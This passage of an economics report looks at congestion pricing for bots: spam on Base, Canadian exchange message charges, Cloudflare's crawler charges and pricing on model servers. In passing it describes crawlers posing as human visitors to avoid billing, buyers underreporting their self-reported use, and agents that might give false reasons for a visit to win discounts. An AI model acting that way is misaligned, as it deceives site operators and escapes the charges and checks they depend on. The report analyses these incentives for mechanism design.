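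The bots also switched programs but kept sending their profits to the same addresses. Flashbots grouped the programs by those addresses and found that two operators were responsible for more than 80 per cent of the spam on Base. Switching programs saved them no fees, because every account paid the same base fee, but it made the market look less concentrated than it was. It would also have let them get around a rate limit on each program.

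AI agents that can search, poll or retry for almost nothing could behave in much the same way. But trading bots are likely to respond to prices more reliably than AI agents do, because they are programmed to weigh fees directly against profits, while a language-model agent may never be shown what its actions are charged.

### Message charges on Canadian exchanges

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC) monitored trading on the country's stock exchanges and recovered its costs from the firms that traded there. Until April 2012, it charged them according to how much they traded. It then also began to charge for messages, including those that placed, changed or cancelled an order. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) studied the effects of this change in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*

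Malinova and colleagues compared March with April for 248 companies, adjusting for differences between companies and for market volatility. Their data linked each message to an account. They classified 94 of the 3,516 accounts as message-intensive, and these sent 82 per cent of all messages.

| | March 2012 | April 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 20.0 million | 14.6 million | −27% |
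| Share from message-intensive accounts | 84.4% | 79.5% | −4.8 points |
| Half the gap between buying and selling prices | 0.064% | 0.070% | +9% |
| Value traded per company per day | $19.3 million | $14.7 million | −24% |

Messages from the intensive accounts fell by 31 per cent, while messages from everyone else fell by only about 4 per cent, judging from the table. This is good evidence that the charge changed behaviour. However, the value of trading fell almost as much as the number of messages, so April may have been a quieter month. The study has no comparable market without the charge to settle this. Malinova and colleagues did not know of any other event that could explain the fall, though, and they cite a chart showing no similar drop in the United States.

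The size of the response is also hard to interpret. The charge turned out to be about 0.022 cents a message, or $55 a day for an average message-intensive account that sent 250,000. But traders did not know this in April, because IIROC divided its costs according to each trader's share of that month's messages and sent the bills in May. Malinova and colleagues think this uncertainty made traders cautious. A platform therefore could not use the fall to predict the effect of a known price.

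Dividing a fixed cost in this way also moves the charge in the wrong direction. If total messages fall by 27 per cent and the cost stays the same, the charge for each remaining message rises by 37 per cent, whereas a congestion toll would fall.

The charge had a side effect because many of the messages were useful. Market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at all times, have to update their prices whenever news arrives. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.01 and news raises its value to $10.05. If the market maker is slow to update the offer, someone buys the share and the market maker loses 4 cents. When updates cost money, market makers send fewer and protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The rise in the table added about 60 cents to the cost of trading $10,000 of shares at the posted price.

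In the 2013 study, institutions paid wider spreads on orders that traded at once, but their returns on those orders improved. Private investors paid no more on such orders but did worse on orders they left waiting for a buyer or seller. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2019) reports that a 2018 version of the same study did find a significant increase in private investors' costs.

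Korajczyk and Murphy examined about 1.2 million institutional trades and found that messages from high-frequency traders fell by about 20 per cent. Institutional trades below about $2 million became more expensive because spreads widened. Larger trades became cheaper, probably because fast traders were less able to adjust their prices while a big order was under way.

A Pigouvian charge on a message should equal the cost the message imposes on others minus the benefit it gives them. If updating a price costs others 0.02 cents in processing but saves them 0.05 cents through narrower spreads, the sender should receive a subsidy of 0.03 cents. IIROC exempted some registered market makers, but not the informal ones that did much of the same work. The micro-taxes on messages that Tomašev and colleagues propose for AI agents could similarly discourage agents from keeping their prices and availability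 up to date.

### Charging web crawlers

AI companies use programs called crawlers to copy web pages, either to train models or to answer users' questions. The crawlers add to a site's server costs and send it few readers. AdExchanger's *Making AI Pay Its Way, With Cloudflare* reports that crawlers copy thousands of pages for every reader they send. The figure comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites and now sells ways to charge crawlers.

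Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes the first version, which started as a private test in July 2025:

1. The crawler requests a page, using a digital signature to prove who runs it.
2. If the site charges that crawler, the server refuses the request with code 402, "payment required", and states the price.
3. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

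A crawler can save a step by stating in its first request the most it will pay. The site sets one price for all its pages but can let chosen crawlers in free. The price does not rise when the servers are busy, and the site can choose whatever price earns it the most, so it is more a price for content than a charge for congestion.

Cloudflare has since let all its paying customers send their own 402 messages (*The next step for content creators in working with AI bots*). In July 2026, it opened a waiting list for a service that can charge for any page, dataset or software tool (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) explains that site owners set a minimum price and crawlers set a maximum bid. The service had reached a closed test by October (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta*).

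Cloudflare also planned, from 15 September 2026, to block AI training crawlers by default on pages with advertising (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*).

There appear to be no public figures for how many crawls anyone has paid for, or for how much traffic fell as a result. The most useful account comes from a podcast by Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers that took part in the test. Its engineer Josh Zhang said that some previously blocked bots stopped sending requests once they received the 402 message, but he gave no numbers. The bots' operators may have stopped trying to crawl the site, or they may have disguised the bots and sent them back.

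According to Zhang, crawlers commonly disguise themselves. Some now run a full web browser and imitate human visitors so well that advertisers pay to show them ads. Such a crawler avoids both charges and rate limits because the site's operator doesn't know whom to bill or count. Stack Overflow's *Beyond block or allow* (2026) adds that sites have long posted instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary and AI companies have largely treated it as optional. Pay per crawl could charge only crawlers that had registered.

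Blocking seems to have had the clearest commercial effect. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* quotes the head of the publisher People Inc, who said that AI companies were coming to negotiate because they could no longer copy its pages for free. This claim comes from an interested party, and it shows bargaining power rather than an efficient price. People Inc could not block Google, which used the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products, because a site that depends on a crawler for readers can't easily threaten to exclude it.

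In the autumn of 2026, Cloudflare moved from charging for crawls to charging for use, for example when a page helps answer a question. Its strategy chief, Stephanie Cohen, told Press Gazette that the company had started with crawls because they were the easiest to measure, but that use was a better sign of quality. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) says AI companies report their own use of content.

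The new charge, based on use, reflects the value of the content more closely but the load on the servers less closely. A crawler that copies 1,000 pages and uses ten would pay for ten, although the site had to serve all 1,000. Cohen expects crawling and use to converge, since a company is unlikely to keep copying pages it doesn't use. But under this charge alone, the crawler's operator pays only its own computing costs for an unused page.

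Self-reporting also gives the buyer a reason to underreport. If each use costs 1 cent and checks detect one unreported use in 100, the penalty for each one detected would have to be about $1 to cancel the savings from underreporting. A new Cloudflare tool that shows publishers how often their content appears in AI answers might help with such checks.

Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, describes a Cloudflare research programme to reduce crawls that find nothing new. If 100 of a site's 10,000 pages change each day, a crawler that knew which ones had changed could make 100 requests instead of 10,000. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*, reports that by November 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive had said OpenAI was paying for hints about which pages had changed.

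The chief executive also said that sites might charge agents less if they explained why they were visiting. Agents would then have a reason to give whichever explanation got the lowest price, so the discount would work only if the site could check the explanation or the agent gained nothing by lying.

Crawlers are the closest of these cases to AI agents, because the same companies run both and both fetch pages in much the same way. But the evidence on how crawlers respond to a price is still anecdotal.

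### Prices on model servers

Agents that use a language model over the internet usually pay by the token. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, processed 0.4 trillion tokens a week in December 2024 and 27 trillion in March 2026. It also lists congestion among customers who share servers as an externality of an agent economy. The growth in tokens does not show how agents respond to prices, because the models and the number of users changed over the same period.

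Providers commonly combine the basic price with rate limits, batch discounts for work that can wait, and priority tiers with faster service at a higher price, each of which resembles part of a congestion charge.

A batch discount moves some work away from busy periods, but it may not move enough. Suppose a request does 4 cents of harm to other customers at noon and 0.2 cents at night. The provider charges 3 cents for immediate service at any hour and 1.5 cents for a batch job that it runs at night. An operator will choose the batch price only if waiting costs it less than 1.5 cents, although moving the job from noon to night would save other customers 3.8 cents. An urgent request sent at night also costs the operator 3 cents, even though it does only 0.2 cents of harm.

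Fixed rate limits have a similar weakness. They can refuse requests at night, when there is plenty of room, and still allow too many at noon if enough accounts are active. Refusals can also add to the load, because an agent that pays nothing for a refused request may keep retrying, like the trading bots. The provider can discourage this by making an account wait longer after each refusal. Operators can also get around a limit by opening more accounts or sending the work to another provider, which may only move the congestion there.

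A seller also has its own reasons for choosing a price. Suppose a provider has no competitors and no running costs. When agents send x hundred requests a minute, the next request is worth 10 − x cents before delay, and delay reduces the value of each request by 0.5x cents.

| Price per request | Requests a minute | External cost of one more request | Provider's revenue a minute | Total value after delay |
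|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 667 | 3.3 cents | $0 | $22.22 |
| 2.5 cents | 500 | 2.5 cents | $12.50 | $25.00 |
| 5 cents | 333 | 1.7 cents | $16.67 | $22.22 |

The Pigouvian price is 2.5 cents, but the provider earns the most by charging 5 cents. That price takes the delay into account, because customers will pay less for a slow service, but it also includes a mark-up unrelated to the harm. In this example, charging 5 cents is exactly as wasteful as giving the service away. A provider with strong competitors would have to charge less, and one that wants to win customers quickly may charge less than the external cost.

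Selling priority can also weaken a provider's reason to fix congestion. Suppose 100 urgent jobs a minute each pay an extra 5 cents to skip a queue, and waiting costs 900 other jobs 1 cent each. Another server would remove the queue for $3 a minute, saving the other jobs $9. But the provider would pay the $3 and lose $5 in priority fees. Unless it can raise its standard price, it is better off keeping the queue.

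A token price also leaves out harm that happens elsewhere, such as the spam an agent sends to someone else's marketplace.

These platforms serve the agents that this kind of charge would cover, but there appears to be no public study of how agents respond to changes in rate limits, batch discounts or priority prices. The providers have the records needed for one.

### The four cases compared

| Case | Charge base | Response | Evasion | Quality of evidence |
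|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum and rollups | Gas, at a price that follows the load | The fee steers use towards a target, but bots took between a quarter and more than half of the gas on some rollups | Bots changed programs, which hid their operators but saved no fees | Proofs about incentives and public transaction records, but estimates of spam vary and one comes from a group promoting a remedy |
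| Canadian exchanges | Messages and trades | Messages fell by 27 per cent and spreads widened by 9 per cent | No documented cases | The strongest: detailed records from before and after the change, but no comparison market |
| Web crawlers | Requests at first, then use reported by the buyer | Some identified bots stopped, and some publishers report more licensing deals | Crawlers pose as human visitors, and buyers could under-report | Weak: mostly announcements, anecdotes and claims by interested companies |
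| Model servers | Tokens, with rate limits, batch discounts and priority tiers | Unknown, although total use has grown very quickly | Operators could open more accounts or switch providers | The weakest: no public measurements of the response |
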